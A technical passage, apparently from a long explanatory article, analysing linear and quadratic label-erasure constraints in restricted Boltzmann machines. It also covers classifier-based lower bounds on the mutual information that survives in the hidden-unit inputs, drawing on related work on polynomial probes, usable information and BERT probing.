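or Wᵀq⁽²⁾W = 0 in matrix form. The pairs must include μ = ν, which covers the squares. The study's supplement lists only products of two different inputs when it derives the condition, but the constraint in the main text and the penalty used in training cover the squares as well. For the 400 hidden units of the digit model, the linear constraint is 400 equations and the quadratic constraint is 80,200.

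The researchers draw an analogy with electrostatics. If the points of class 1 were positive charges and those of class 0 negative charges, q⁽¹⁾ would correspond to the dipole moment, which measures how far apart the centres of the positive and negative charges lie. The matrix q⁽²⁾ would correspond to the quadrupole tensor, which describes how the two charge distributions differ in shape.

### Equal covariances require equal means

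The study describes q⁽²⁾ as the difference between the covariance matrices of the two classes. This is exact only under a condition on the means. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the class means and C₁ and C₀ the class covariance matrices. The average of v vᵀ within a class is its covariance matrix plus the product of its mean with itself, so

q⁽²⁾ = p(1 − p)[C₁ − C₀ + m₁m₁ᵀ − m₀m₀ᵀ].

Multiplying by the weights on both sides gives the same expression for the hidden-unit inputs:

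Wᵀq⁽²⁾W = p(1 − p)[Wᵀ(C₁ − C₀)W + (Wᵀm₁)(Wᵀm₁)ᵀ − (Wᵀm₀)(Wᵀm₀)ᵀ].

If the linear constraint holds, then Wᵀm₁ = Wᵀm₀ and the last two terms cancel. The quadratic constraint then holds exactly when WᵀC₁W = WᵀC₀W, which means the inputs have the same variances and correlations in both classes.

Without the linear constraint, the quadratic one may not even stop a linear probe from recovering the label. Suppose images have two pixels, and class 1 always lights the first while class 0 always lights the second. A hidden unit with weights (1, −1) then receives +1 from class 1 and −1 from class 0. The square of this input is 1 for both classes, so the unit satisfies the quadratic constraint, but the sign of the input always identifies the class.

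It therefore matters whether the models that the study calls quadratic also obey the linear constraint, and the published descriptions do not settle this. For the digit and spin models in which every hidden unit obeys the quadratic constraint, the paper cites only that constraint. It mentions using both only for spin models with one released unit, a hidden unit exempt from the constraints. The researchers' software package, AdvRBMs, can apply both at once, since its training function takes the linear and quadratic constraints as separate arguments, according to JuliaHub's documentation. Simple classifiers could not recover the digit from the inputs of the quadratic digit model, which suggests that the class means were at least close. An explicit linear constraint could have caused this, or the quadratic penalty could have brought the means together during training.

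The quadratic constraint as defined has no effect on the spins, so they need a different matrix. Flipping every spin turns a configuration with an up majority into one with a down majority, but leaves the energy and every product v_i v_j unchanged. The average products are therefore the same in both classes, and q⁽²⁾ is zero. By the same symmetry, all products of an even number of spins have equal averages in the two classes. Once the linear constraint holds, any remaining difference in moments must be in products of three, five or a larger odd number of inputs.

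To obtain a usable constraint, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues added a weak external field that favours up spins and worked out how q⁽²⁾ responds. To first order it is proportional to the field, with coefficients proportional to

Q_ij = ⟨|Σ_k v_k| v_i v_j⟩ − ⟨|Σ_k v_k|⟩⟨v_i v_j⟩.

This matrix measures how the correlations between pairs of spins vary with the size of the majority. A constraint based on it therefore limits information about the size of the majority as well as its direction, which is stricter than the original definition requires. The constraint also affects the use of the class means. If a hidden unit has equal weights on all sites, its weight vector points along q⁽¹⁾, and wᵀQw is positive because the squared sum of the spins is larger when the majority is larger. The constraint therefore excludes a unit with exactly equal weights, but not every unit whose weights have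 some component along q⁽¹⁾.

### A penalty instead of a projection

A weight vector that violates the linear constraint can be corrected with one subtraction, because the vectors that satisfy the constraint form a subspace. The solutions of the quadratic constraint don't form a subspace. In the two-pixel example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy w₁² − w₂² = 0, but their sum (2, 0) does not. The quadratic constraint also couples the hidden units, so correcting each weight vector separately isn't enough.

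The researchers instead subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood and maximised

L − χ‖Wᵀq⁽²⁾W‖²,

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They set the penalty weight χ to 100 and report similar results with 10 and 1000. To find the gradient, consider a small change dW in the weights. It changes Wᵀq⁽²⁾W by dWᵀq⁽²⁾W + Wᵀq⁽²⁾dW, and because q⁽²⁾ is symmetric, both terms contribute equally to the change in the squared norm. The gradient of the squared norm is therefore

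4 q⁽²⁾W Wᵀq⁽²⁾W.

The supplement gives the gradient of half the squared norm, which has a factor of 2 instead of 4, and multiplies it by χ in each update. The update as described therefore applies half the penalty in the formula, equivalent to a weight of 50. This difference is unlikely to matter, because results were similar for weights between 10 and 1000.

A penalty enforces the constraint only approximately. Training settles where the gradients of the likelihood and the penalty balance, so the products of inputs can keep a small correlation with the label. The size of the penalty also doesn't reliably indicate how much information remains. The penalty depends on the fourth power of the weights, so halving every weight divides it by 16. But a probe can recover exactly as much from the halved inputs by doubling its coefficients for single inputs and quadrupling those for products.

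For a more exact approach, the package also has a function, listed on JuliaHub, that projects a matrix X onto the solutions of AᵀX + XᵀA = 0. If A is q⁽²⁾W and X is a small change to the weights, X satisfies this equation when it leaves Wᵀq⁽²⁾W unchanged to first order. Projecting each gradient this way would keep weights that started on the constraint close to it, but small errors would build up over many steps. The experiments in the paper used the penalty instead.

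### How much of q⁽²⁾ the data can determine

For images of 784 pixels, q⁽¹⁾ has 784 entries and q⁽²⁾ has 307,720 distinct entries. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues estimated both from the same images, so sampling noise makes up a much larger share of q⁽²⁾ than of q⁽¹⁾. They tested only the linear constraint with scarce labels.

To judge which directions are reliable, they used the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. Suppose that N variables are independent and each has a variance of 1. Their true correlation matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues equal 1. A correlation matrix estimated from B samples has eigenvalues scattered around 1, and for large N and B they fill the range between

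λ₋ = (1 − √r)² and λ₊ = (1 + √r)², with r = N/B.

An eigenvalue inside this range could arise from noise alone, whereas one well above λ₊ indicates real structure. For the digits, the researchers put λ₊ at about 1.6 and report that only 60 of the 784 eigenvalues exceed it for the 0s, and 61 for the 1s.

These counts are only a rough guide to q⁽²⁾. The paper calls them eigenvalues of q⁽²⁾, but it gives one count per digit, and q⁽²⁾ is a single matrix comparing the two digits. The counts therefore probably refer to each digit's own correlation matrix. A threshold of 1.6 corresponds to about 11,000 images, roughly the number for both digits together. For one digit, with about 6,000 images, the threshold would be about 1.85, and fewer eigenvalues might exceed it. Either way, the data can reliably determine only a small fraction of the 784 directions.

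The researchers suggest replacing q⁽²⁾ with a version that keeps only its top components. This would leave the weights free in the remaining directions, because a weight vector made up entirely of directions with eigenvalue zero satisfies the constraint automatically. In practice they left the selection to the penalty. For a single hidden unit whose weight vector has components c_k along the eigenvectors of q⁽²⁾, with eigenvalues λ_k, the penalty is

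χ(Σ_k λ_k c_k²)².

The penalty's slope with respect to c_k is proportional to λ_k c_k, so components with small eigenvalues have little effect. This prevents training from using much of the model's freedom on noise. But the penalty also does little to remove a real difference between the class covariances if that difference is too small to stand out from the noise, and a classifier trained on many more labelled examples might find it.

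### The exclusive-or example

In the earlier example, class 1 consists of the points where x and y have the same sign, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 0 of the points where they have opposite signs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The class means are equal, so q⁽¹⁾ = 0, and the linear constraint allows hidden units to receive x and y unchanged and keep the full 1 bit of information about the label.

To compute q⁽²⁾, note that x² and y² are always 1. The product xy is 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, and it averages zero over all the data. Therefore

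⟨u v vᵀ⟩ = ½ [[1, 1], [1, 1]], ⟨v vᵀ⟩ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]],

and with ⟨u⟩ = ½,

q⁽²⁾ = ½ [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

For two hidden units with weights (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the quadratic constraint becomes a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ = 0. Pairing a unit with itself gives a₁a₂ = 0, so every weight vector must lie on one of the two axes. If one unit had weights (a₁, 0) and another (0, b₂), the constraint would require a₁b₂ = 0, so a₁ or b₂ would have to be zero. All hidden units must therefore use the same axis. Their inputs are then all multiples of x, or all multiples of y, and each variable is independent of the label. The mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0, but the representation also loses one of its two dimensions.

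The pairwise condition is essential here. Checking the hidden units one at a time would allow weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) together, because each satisfies the constraint on its own.

### How many dimensions the constraint leaves

The loss of half the dimensions is an instance of a general limit that follows from linear algebra, though the study does not derive it. Let a, b and z be the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of q⁽²⁾, so that a + b + z = N. Let S be the span of the constrained weight vectors w_μ. For any w and w′ in S, wᵀq⁽²⁾w′ expands into a weighted sum of terms w_μᵀq⁽²⁾w_ν, all of which are zero. Therefore wᵀq⁽²⁾w = 0 for every w in S.

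Now take the a-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Every non-zero vector w in it satisfies wᵀq⁽²⁾w > 0, so none of these vectors can belong to S. Two subspaces of an N-dimensional space that share only the origin have dimensions adding up to at most N. The dimension of S is therefore at most N − a, which equals b + z. The same argument for the negative eigenvalues gives a + z. Together,

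dim S ≤ min(a, b) + z.

Some choice of weights always reaches this limit. Take an eigenvector e of length 1 with eigenvalue λ > 0, and an eigenvector f of length 1 with eigenvalue −κ < 0. The weight vector

w = e/√λ + f/√κ

satisfies wᵀq⁽²⁾w = 1 − 1 = 0, because the excess of class 1 along e cancels its deficit along f. One can form min(a, b) such pairs from different eigenvectors and add the z directions with eigenvalue zero. All these weight vectors satisfy the constraint together. In the exclusive-or example the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, so a = b = 1, z = 0, and the limit is one dimension.

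For a two-class label, the linear constraint removes at most one dimension, however the data are distributed, but the quadratic constraint can remove far more. If q⁽²⁾ for the digits had 392 positive and 392 negative eigenvalues, the weights could span at most 392 of the 784 dimensions. If only 60 eigenvalues were nonzero, 30 of each sign, the limit would be 30 + 724 = 754. Imposing the constraint exactly on a noisy estimate could therefore remove hundreds of dimensions to eliminate differences that may not exist. This is another reason to concentrate on the top components.

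The worst case occurs when the classes have equal means and one varies more than the other in every direction. All the eigenvalues of q⁽²⁾ then have the same sign, so min(a, b) + z is zero and only zero weights satisfy the constraint. Adding the linear constraint lowers the limit by at most one, since requiring weights to be orthogonal to one vector removes at most one dimension from any subspace.

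A model can have 400 hidden units even if their weight vectors span only ten dimensions, though the units' inputs would then be combinations of just ten numbers. Released units do not count towards the limit on dimensions. A model trained with a penalty can also exceed this limit, because its weights satisfy the constraint only approximately.

Edits to a finished representation face the same limit if they apply one linear map to every data point. Quirke and Belrose (2025) point out in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that projecting everything to zero equalises the class covariances but removes all information. Their quadratic version of LEACE avoids the limit by applying a different map to each class, so it needs the label of every point it edits.

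### Polynomial probes

The quadratic constraint protects against probes that combine the inputs and their products linearly. Quirke and Belrose proved the general result for polynomial predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree n gives each class a score of the form

η(I) = b + Σ_μ A_μ I_μ + Σ_μν A_μν I_μ I_ν + … ,

where the sum continues up to products of n inputs. A linear predictor has n = 1 and a quadratic one has n = 2. Their first theorem states that if every product of up to n inputs has the same average in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree n achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess.

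The proof follows the one for linear predictors. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with the average score of its class cannot increase the expected loss. For a polynomial predictor that average is

E[η(I) | u] = b + Σ_μ A_μ E[I_μ | u] + Σ_μν A_μν E[I_μ I_ν | u] + … .

By assumption, none of the terms depends on the class, so the replacement is a constant guess, and the polynomial predictor cannot do better.

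A second theorem gives the converse for losses that meet certain conditions on their slopes, including the usual logarithmic loss. If the best constant guess is already optimal among polynomial predictors of degree n, then every product of up to n inputs must have the same average in every class. The proof sets the slope of the loss with respect to each coefficient to zero. For a two-class logistic probe at the constant guess, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A_μν is

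⟨u I_μ I_ν⟩ − p⟨I_μ I_ν⟩ = w_μᵀ q⁽²⁾ w_ν.

If even one pair of hidden units violates the constraint, this slope is not zero, and a quadratic probe can improve by changing that coefficient.

The theorem requires equal averages at every order up to n, so protection against all quadratic predictors requires both the linear and the quadratic constraint. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues state that the quadratic constraint alone stops a classifier with quadratic features, which is correct if those features are only products and squares. If the classifier also receives the inputs themselves, it can separate the classes in the two-pixel example, where the input is +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

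The guarantee also applies only up to degree n and, as in the linear case, covers convex loss rather than accuracy. In the earlier example with values of ±1 and ±9, the two classes have equal means and an average square of 9, so both constraints are satisfied. A simple threshold is still right 90 percent of the time, and a cubic probe classifies every value correctly. The polynomial I(25 − I²) is positive at +1 and −9, the two values in class 1, and negative at −1 and +9, the two values in class 0.

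In principle one could add constraints for each higher order, but their number grows quickly. With 400 hidden units, the inputs have about 10.7 million distinct products of three and about 1.08 billion of four. The data-dependent part also grows. For 784 pixels, the third-order counterpart of q⁽²⁾ has about 81 million distinct entries, and one would have to estimate them all from a few thousand images of each digit.

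A high polynomial degree is also no guarantee against small neural networks. Suppose an input is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class 1. In class 0 it is 0 with probability ¾, and +2 or −2 with probability ⅛ each. In both classes the mean is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0. No polynomial probe of degree three or lower gains anything, and the first difference appears in the average fourth power, which is 1 in class 1 and 4 in class 0. Yet the function ||I| − 1| is 0 throughout class 1 and 1 throughout class 0, and a network with one hidden layer of four units can compute it as

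max(0, −I − 1) + max(0, I + 1) − 2 max(0, I) + 2 max(0, I − 1).

### Kernels and the limit of all orders

The result for polynomials is a special case of a condition that Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues derive for any fixed set of features. Let φ(I) be a list of numbers computed from the inputs, such as all their products up to degree n. A linear probe on φ(I) cannot beat the constant guess if and only if

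⟨u φ(I)⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨φ(I)⟩ = 0.

This is the linear constraint applied to the features instead of the inputs, and it means the two classes have the same average φ.

Kernel methods can use very long lists of features φ(I) without writing them out. They need only the kernel k(I, I′) = φ(I) · φ(I′), a function that compares two data points. The study uses the word "kernel" for φ itself. The kernel (1 + I · I′)ⁿ, for example, corresponds to a list of every product of up to n inputs, each multiplied by a fixed positive number. A polynomial probe of degree n can therefore use dot products between data points instead of computing every product in the list.

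The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|I − I′|²/2s²), corresponds to an infinite list with products of every degree, as one can see by expanding the exponential as a power series. The length s sets the distance over which two points count as similar. One number then measures how far apart the classes' average features are:

D² = E[k(I, I′) | both in class 1] + E[k(I, I′) | both in class 0] − 2E[k(I, I′) | one in each class],

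where I and I′ are independent draws. For the Gaussian kernel, D² is zero only if the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both classes. In that case the mutual information is zero and no classifier of any kind can recover the label. Equal averages of every finite product would also guarantee identical distributions for bounded data such as pixels, but not for some distributions with heavy tails.

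In the exclusive-or example, suppose the hidden units receive both x and y, and set s = 1. Two independent draws from one class are equally likely to be identical or at opposite corners, so their average similarity is ½(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.51. Two points from different classes are always 2 apart, so their similarity is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. This gives D² ≈ 0.75, even though the class means are equal. If all the weights lie on the x axis, the hidden units receive only x, which takes the same two values equally often in both classes, so D² is zero.

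Reducing D² during training would thus address all orders with a single penalty, but it would be less simple than the first two constraints. One can compute q⁽¹⁾ and q⁽²⁾ once, before training, and then set the labels aside, whereas D² depends on the weights through the distance between every pair of inputs, so one would have to recompute it from labelled data as the weights change. On a finite sample, D² also cannot reach exactly zero unless the two classes contain the same input vectors in the same proportions. For images that are all different, this generally requires weights that are zero or discard nearly everything, so in practice one could only make D² small and would still need to test how much information remained.

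## Estimating the surviving information with classifiers of growing size

The linear and quadratic constraints prevent particular kinds of probe from recovering the label, but other kinds may still succeed. To measure how much label information remains, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained classifiers to approximate P(u | I), the true probability of each label given the hidden-unit inputs. They then used the classifiers' scores to compute lower bounds on the mutual information.

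### Deriving the bound

Let Q(u | I) be the probability that a classifier assigns to the label u when it receives the inputs I. Gibbs' inequality compares Q with the true probabilities P. It follows from the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1. For any fixed I,

Σ_u P(u | I) ln[Q(u | I)/P(u | I)] ≤ Σ_u P(u | I)[Q(u | I)/P(u | I) − 1] = Σ_u Q(u | I) − Σ_u P(u | I) = 0.

Averaging over I and converting to bits gives

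E[log₂ Q(u | I)] ≤ E[log₂ P(u | I)].

The right-hand side is −H(u | I), the negative of the conditional entropy. The negative of the left-hand side is the classifier's cross-entropy, its average logarithmic loss in bits. The cross-entropy is therefore never less than H(u | I), and since MI(u; I) = H(u) − H(u | I),

MI(u; I) ≥ H(u) − cross-entropy.

The gap between the two sides is

E_I[Σ_u P(u | I) log₂(P(u | I)/Q(u | I))],

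the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the classifier's probabilities to the true ones. It is zero only if the classifier assigns the true probabilities for essentially every I that occurs. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) attributes the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and gives the same gap. Researchers continue to use it: *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves it again for use with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

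The averages must be over the distribution that produced the data, not over the classifier's training examples. Suppose someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A classifier that memorised every training example would have a cross-entropy of zero on those examples, so the formula would give one bit, although the true mutual information is zero. The researchers therefore evaluated their classifiers on examples held out from training.

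### Why confidence matters as well as accuracy

Because the bound uses the logarithmic loss, two equally accurate classifiers can give very different values. The table below is for a balanced two-class label, with an entropy of 1 bit, and classifiers that choose the correct class 90 percent of the time. Each classifier assigns a fixed probability to the class it chooses.

| Probability assigned to the chosen class | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
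|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 | 1.329 | −0.33 |

The classifier that assigns 0.9 is calibrated because that probability matches its accuracy. The one that assigns 0.999 makes the same decisions, but each mistake incurs a loss of log₂(1/0.001), or about 10 bits. One mistake in ten cancels nearly everything it gains on the nine correct predictions. We learn nothing from a negative value, as in the last row, because mutual information is never negative.

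This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct. Dividing the log-odds of the 0.999 classifier by about 3.1 lowers its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 and raises the bound from 0.002 to 0.53 bits, without changing any of its decisions. One can fit the divisor on a separate set of labelled examples. The supplement to the 2023 study does not describe such a step.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the mutual information, even for the best possible classifier. If the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on a balanced two-class label is 90 percent, the mutual information lies between 0.53 and 0.8 bits. It is 0.53 if every prediction is equally uncertain, and 0.8 if the representation determines the label for 80 percent of the data and gives no indication for the other 20 percent, where a guess is right half the time. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*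 (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) derives limits on the mutual information estimate that a classifier of known accuracy can give. For a balanced two-class label and 90 percent accuracy, the upper limit is 0.9 bits. The lower limit depends on the smallest probability the classifier assigns to a correct label, and is about −0.9 bits if that probability is 0.001.

The held-out average also has sampling error. For the calibrated classifier in the table, the loss is 0.15 bits on a correct prediction and 3.32 bits on a wrong one, with a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. With 2,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the bound is about 0.02 bits.

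### The 36 classifiers

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained 36 classifiers of increasing capacity:

- one perceptron, which is a linear probe with no hidden layer;
- 11 networks with one hidden layer, whose width doubles from 1 to 1,024 units;
- 7 networks with a first hidden layer of 128 units and a second of 1 to 64;
- 8 networks with a first hidden layer of 256 units and a second of 1 to 128;
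- 9 networks with a first hidden layer of 512 units and a second of 1 to 256.

The second-layer widths also double at each step. The hidden units use the SELU function, which is a straight line for positive values and levels off for negative ones. The researchers trained every classifier with the Adam optimiser for 50,000 updates, using 128 examples per update and a learning rate of 0.001, and checked that accuracy and cross-entropy on the training data had stopped changing.

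The supplement describes fitting the classifiers to the inputs of the RBM's hidden units, but it gives their input size as the number of raw data values, such as pixels. If the digit classifiers received the 400 hidden-unit inputs, as the main text indicates, the two-output perceptron had 802 parameters and the widest network had 412,674.

A classifier with only one hidden unit can already use class information that the linear constraint does not remove. SELU is an increasing function, so the classifier still divides the representation with a flat boundary, but it can stretch and compress the score before converting it into a probability. In the earlier example with values of ±1 and ±9, the two classes have equal means before SELU and means of about 0.77 and −0.05 after it. The classifier can therefore achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

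Most of the 36 classifiers form nested families, in which each larger network can reproduce any smaller one. A network with 64 hidden units can reproduce one with 32 if half its units have outgoing weights of zero. A hidden unit can also reproduce a linear score if a large bias keeps it on the linear part of SELU, provided the scores are bounded, as they are for binary images. The network with one hidden unit can therefore reproduce the linear probe. By the same argument, the networks that add a second layer to a first layer of 512 units can reproduce the network with only that first layer. None of the two-layer classifiers can reproduce the one with a single layer of 1,024 units.

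### Why the bound can fall as classifiers grow

With unlimited data and perfect training, replacing a family of classifiers with a larger one that contains it cannot lower the bound. The larger family includes the smaller family's best classifier, so its lowest cross-entropy is no higher.

A large classifier can fit chance patterns in a finite training set. For the digits, 50,000 updates of 128 examples make about 500 passes through the roughly 12,700 standard training images of 0s and 1s. A wide network may fit all of those images and become nearly certain about each one. If it is just as confident about new images, its mistakes on them add many bits to its loss, as in the last rows of the table. The bound can then drop, or even become negative, although the representation hasn't changed. A drop at the right-hand end of a capacity curve is therefore a sign of overfitting.

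According to the study's supplement, the bound is tighter for more complex classifiers as long as they don't overfit, so it proposes the highest held-out value as the estimate of the mutual information. This is reasonable, but the highest of 36 noisy values is biased upward. If all 36 classifiers had a true score of zero and independent errors of 0.02 bits, the highest score would average about 0.04 bits. Errors measured on the same images are correlated, which reduces the bias. A bias of 0.04 bits hardly matters for a value near 1, but it would matter for a claim that a constraint had left only a few hundredths of a bit.

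The remedy is to choose the classifier on one held-out set and score it on another. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) did this for the language model BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of various sizes, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on separate test data. The supplement to the RBM study mentions only one held-out set in its procedure.

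### Usable information

The bound for a given family of classifiers has a meaning of its own, apart from how close it comes to the mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined it as follows. Let V be a family of classifiers that includes the constant guesses. The remaining uncertainty for that family is the lowest expected loss that any member can achieve,

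H_V(u | I) = inf over Q in V of E[−log₂ Q(u | I)].

Without the representation, the best member makes the best constant guess, and its loss is H_V(u). The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

I_V(I → u) = H_V(u) − H_V(u | I).

It is never negative, because a member of the family can always ignore the representation. It is zero if the representation and the label are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals the mutual information. For any family of neural networks that can make every constant guess, H_V(u) is simply H(u), and so

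held-out bound ≤ I_V(I → u) ≤ MI(u; I).

The first inequality holds on average for a classifier trained on other data, and the difference between its two sides reflects imperfect training. The difference between the two sides of the second inequality is information that no classifier in the family can use.

The linear constraint makes the usable information exactly zero for linear probes, and adding the quadratic constraint makes it exactly zero for quadratic probes too. The results from the 36 classifiers estimate how usable information increases with classifier capacity.

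In the earlier example of two random signs x and y, a linear probe recovers no information about whether they agree, and a network with two hidden units recovers the full bit. A network with one SELU unit can get arbitrarily close to 0.31 bits. It does this by isolating one corner of the square, where the label is certain, and predicting the same label probabilities for the other three corners, where one label is twice as common as the other.

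Processing can increase usable information, as it did in the four-class model of Ravfogel and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' example of an encrypted message, the encrypted text and a public key in principle determine the plain text, so decrypting adds no mutual information about the topic. But a practical language classifier can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text. The linear constraint can have the opposite effect to decryption, making label information harder to extract without removing it.

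The average can also hide large differences between examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses pointwise usable information, which compares the log-probability of the correct label with and without the representation for a single example. For the calibrated classifier with 90 percent accuracy, the value is 0.85 bits for each correct prediction and −2.32 bits for each wrong one, and the average is again 0.53 bits. This measure could identify the images whose digit can still be predicted from a constrained RBM's representation.

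Researchers interpret the gap between usable and mutual information differently. Xu and colleagues treat the limits of the classifier family as part of the quantity they want to measure. Choi and colleagues keep the original definition of mutual information and regard a weak probe's result as an inaccurate estimate of it. To test this, they predicted spoken words from the layers of a 24-layer speech model. Linear probes gave the highest estimate in the middle layers, even though the true mutual information cannot increase from one layer to the next. When they also trained all the layers above the probed one, which makes the probe much more powerful, the estimates were higher throughout. For erasure, mutual information is the relevant measure when someone wants protection against every possible classifier, and usable information is relevant when the likely classifiers are limited.

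### High values, low values and plateaus

Apart from sampling error, a high held-out value proves that the information is present. If one network achieves a bound of 0.95 bits, the mutual information is at least about 0.95 bits. This holds however the researcher found the network, as long as they didn't use the test data to train or choose it.

A low estimate does not prove that the label information is gone. For example, suppose the label is the sign of the product of 30 independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every product of up to 29 inputs has the same average in both classes, so no polynomial probe of degree 29 or lower gains anything. The inputs have about a billion possible combinations, and a network trained in the usual way on 12,000 of them would almost certainly do no better than chance on new ones. The capacity curve would be flat at zero, even though the true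 mutual information is 1 bit.

Estimates from real data can also miss information. Pimentel and colleagues measured how uncertain a classifier remained about a word's part of speech when given BERT's representation of the word. They compared this with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's representation identifies the word, it also determines the fastText vector and must contain at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The best of their 50 networks therefore missed at least 0.13 bits of the information in BERT's representation, apart from sampling error.

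A plateau is better evidence than a single low value, because it shows that widening the network no longer helps. But it shows this for only one type of network. All the networks in the sweep have the same training data, optimiser and general design, so they may all miss the same information. Quirke and Belrose trained networks on images from which they had erased the class means. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 units did not make the classes easier to learn, on either the edited or the original images. However, a modern convolutional network learned the linearly erased images with a lower total loss than an ordinary multilayer network.

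The same problem affects adversarial training. Xu and colleagues took representations trained with other researchers' methods to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, and tried to recover the attribute with other families. On three datasets common in fairness research, the other families generally recovered more information about the attribute than the family used in training.

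### Exact inputs can identify the data point

For the constrained RBM, there is a stronger reason not to treat a low value as an estimate of mutual information. Two data points v and v′ produce the same hidden-unit inputs only if

Wᵀ(v − v′) = 0,

that is, if their difference is orthogonal to every weight vector. If no two data points differ by such a vector, the inputs I identify v exactly, and one could in principle recover v from them. By the data-processing inequality, the inputs cannot contain more information about the label than v does, and v, as a function of the inputs, cannot contain more than they do. Therefore

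MI(u; I) = MI(u; v).

In that case the constraint has not reduced the mutual information at all. It has reduced only the usable information.

The condition is easy to meet for binary images. A single hidden unit can be enough: with weights of 1, 2 and 4 on three pixels, its input takes a different value from 0 to 7 for each of the eight possible images. The difference between two binary images consists of −1s, 0s and 1s, so only finitely many differences are possible. For each difference not parallel to q⁽¹⁾, the allowed weight vectors orthogonal to it form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole allowed space. With probability 1, a weight vector drawn at random from the allowed space therefore lies in none of these subspaces. Trained weights aren't random draws, but two images would give the same hidden-unit inputs only if the weights of every hidden unit exactly satisfied an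 additional equation.

The linear constraint therefore deletes only differences parallel to q⁽¹⁾. For the digits, some pixels distinguish 0s from 1s much better than others, so the entries of q⁽¹⁾ have many different sizes, and no difference between two binary images is parallel to it. For the Ising model, all entries of q⁽¹⁾ are equal, so the constraint merges only the all-up and all-down configurations with each other. Every other configuration can keep its own set of inputs, which still determines the direction of its majority.

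The quadratic constraint leaves fewer directions for the weights and may merge more data points. In the exclusive-or example, it merges points from different classes, and the full bit disappears. But the digit models obey the constraint only approximately, and the training penalty doesn't force different images to merge. In the study, their capacity curve levels off below 1 bit. The safest reading is that these classifiers can use less information, though the rest may still be present.

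Pimentel and colleagues made the same argument about language models. They assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique representation, which is plausible because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Under this assumption, BERT's representations of a sentence determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the text does. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT, and that future work should measure how easily one can extract information. For an RBM, the assumption is easier to check because the representation is a single matrix product.

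Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with videos of moving digits. When the digits move according to fixed rules, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to tell which frames are close together in time. Usable information, measured with a neural network that predicts images, recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

### Noise and finite precision

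The one-to-one argument depends on exact inputs, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the limited precision of computers. Limited precision alone makes little difference for the digit model. An image of 784 binary pixels contains at most 784 bits. One input stored as a 32-bit number cannot identify every possible image, but 400 such inputs have 12,800 bits in total.

Adding noise can remove almost all the information about the class. Suppose an input is exactly 0 in class 0, and either +0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability in class 1. The class means are equal, but the exact input contains the full bit of class information. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the mutual information to about 0.00001 bits, because the noise is much larger than the differences between the classes.

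An RBM already contains such noise because each hidden unit's state is a random draw. Changing an input by 0.001 changes the probability that the unit is on by at most 0.00025. The mutual information between the label and one draw of the hidden states, MI(u; h), can therefore be much smaller than MI(u; I), and a constraint can reduce it even if the inputs still identify every image. The study gave its classifiers the inputs, so it did not measure MI(u; h) directly. Averaging repeated draws for the same image would gradually recover the inputs, since the averages approach the underlying probabilities.

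### Why the known limit on such bounds does not apply

Measuring mutual information from samples has a fundamental limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N of at least 50, the value it gives is at most

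2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The reason is that a sample cannot rule out a distribution with only about N² different outcomes, and such a distribution has an entropy of about 2 ln N. Certifying hundreds of bits would require an impossibly large sample.

With 2,000 samples the limit is about 20 nats, or 29 bits. A two-class label has at most 1 bit of entropy and a label for the ten digits has at most 3.3, so the theorem doesn't restrict them in practice. These labels have few possible values, so their entropy is also easy to estimate. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each replaced by a cross-entropy. Their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both terms can be too high. For a balanced two-class label, the first term is known to be 1 bit, so only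 the second can be too high and the result is a lower bound.

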